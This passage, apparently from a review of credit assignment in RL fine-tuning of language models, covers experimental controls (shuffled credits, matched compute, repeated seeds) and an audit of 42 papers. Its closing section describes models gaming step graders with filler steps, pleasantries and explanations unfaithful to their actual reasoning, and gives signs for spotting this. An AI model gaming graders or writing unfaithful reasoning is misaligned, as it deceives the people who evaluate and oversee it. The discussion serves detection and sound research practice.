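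Results also varied widely between runs. The later checkpoint's average gain of 4.5 points came from 16 runs, but nearly all of it was due to one run that rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points each. An experimenter who trained only once could have concluded that coin-flip rewards work very well or that they do nothing.

This matters for credit assignment because many experiments use Qwen models and mathematics benchmarks, and report gains of only a few points over GRPO. Comparing with GRPO on the same model removes much of the problem, since both methods can benefit from the model's existing behaviors. But changing the credits also changes clipping, entropy and the size of the updates, so a new method may amplify those behaviors faster than GRPO does without identifying better steps.

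### Controls for a credit claim

The most direct control is to shuffle the credits among the units of each sample. This keeps the set of credits but breaks their connection to the content. If GRPO scores 50, the new method 54 and the shuffled version 53, placement explains little of the gain. If the shuffled version scores 47, placement matters, but the useful improvement is still the 4 points over GRPO, not the 7 over the shuffled version. Shuffling removed the whole gain when Hu and colleagues applied it to DATC, and most of the gain in CAST's ablation.

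Shuffling the weights can still shrink the updates, because it may move large weights from uncertain tokens to near-certain ones, whose gradients are tiny. Shuffling only among tokens of similar probability reduces this problem. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) instead uses a control that gives each token a random weight between 0 and 1. These weights average 0.5, so they also halve the average credit unless the code rescales them.

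Equal average weights don't guarantee equal updates either. Suppose a tenth of the tokens get a weight of 5.5 and the rest get 0.5. The average is 1, but if the tokens' gradients are equally large and unrelated, the whole gradient becomes

$$\sqrt{0.1 \times 5.5^2 + 0.9 \times 0.5^2} \approx 1.8$$

times as long. An optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts for the typical size of gradients, removes part of this difference but not all of it. Experimenters should therefore measure gradient sizes and match them, or try several learning rates for each method.

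The methods being compared should also use the same total computation. VinePPO's continuations for a 300-token solution took about 13,500 tokens, enough for 45 more complete answers, so a fair GRPO run should get those extra answers. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes such a budget-matched baseline, which replaces its method's continuations with additional full attempts. Another control in the paper replaces the judge that selects important segments with a random choice of one to four consecutive turns and leaves everything else the same. If a method uses a grader or a teacher, its total should also include the computation used to train it.

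Experimenters should tune the broadcast baseline as much as the new method. In one of the SDPO comparisons, tuning GRPO for the task raised its score by 11 points. Experimenters should also test the original model fairly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least outperform the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

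Repeated training runs show whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would produce. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better. *ForkGRPO* (2026) uses five seeds for its ablations and starts every run from the same checkpoint. But each run lasts only ten updates, so the design is better for measuring early gains than for detecting a later collapse.

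The comparison should include more than one model family, and a run with random rewards can show how much a particular model improves without useful feedback. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends both. Random rewards test whether the outcome matters, while shuffled credits test whether the placement of credit matters. A quick check before training, such as whether the token scores track success at all, can also prevent a failed run.

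### What published comparisons report

Zhang audited the full text of 42 papers on credit assignment for language models. The sample isn't random, so the counts describe these papers and not the whole field:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that credits whole episodes | 40 of 42 |
| Ablation of the credit component | 39 of 42 |
| Same model, data and budget | 19 fully, 21 partly, 2 not applicable |
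| Extra cost of credit assignment | 21 with numbers, 2 with a numerical proxy, 12 in words only, 6 not reported, 1 not applicable |
| Uncertainty | 10 from repeated training, 9 from other tests, 2 unclear, 21 not reported |

Nearly all the papers include an ablation, but fewer than half fully match the model, data and budget. An ablation that just removes the credit component leaves plain GRPO, so it can't distinguish gains due to well-placed credit from those due to a larger update or more computation. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated the training, compared with nine of the 27 on agents. Seven of the 42 papers repeated only the evaluation.

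When information is missing, readers often can't tell whether a small gain came from better credit assignment, though the method may still be effective. Zhang declines to rank the methods by their published scores for similar reasons.

### What training reinforces by accident

Accuracy can improve even when training reinforces steps that make success less likely. Suppose a step lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6. Broadcasting still reinforces that step in the 60% of answers that succeed, and a small group may contain only successful answers. *ForkGRPO* measures this directly by counting how often a segment lowers the estimated chance of success in an answer that succeeds, and how often a segment raises it in one that fails.

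Faulty reasoning that never changes the answer is more likely to persist, and if the model already reasons that way often, clipping may make this more common. Uesato and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in trace error, so a developer should also check the reasoning behind correct answers. This check needs a separate judge, such as a person or a grader that wasn't used in training.

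Step graders create a different problem, in which the model learns to write text that the grader scores highly. The filler steps in Gao and colleagues' experiment and the empty pleasantries in PURE's were easy to spot, but fluent explanations that don't reflect how the model reached its answer would be much harder to notice. Some developers therefore hide the reasoning text from graders. Where a grader does score it, the warning signs are step scores that rise while final-answer accuracy stays flat, and sudden changes in the number or length of steps.
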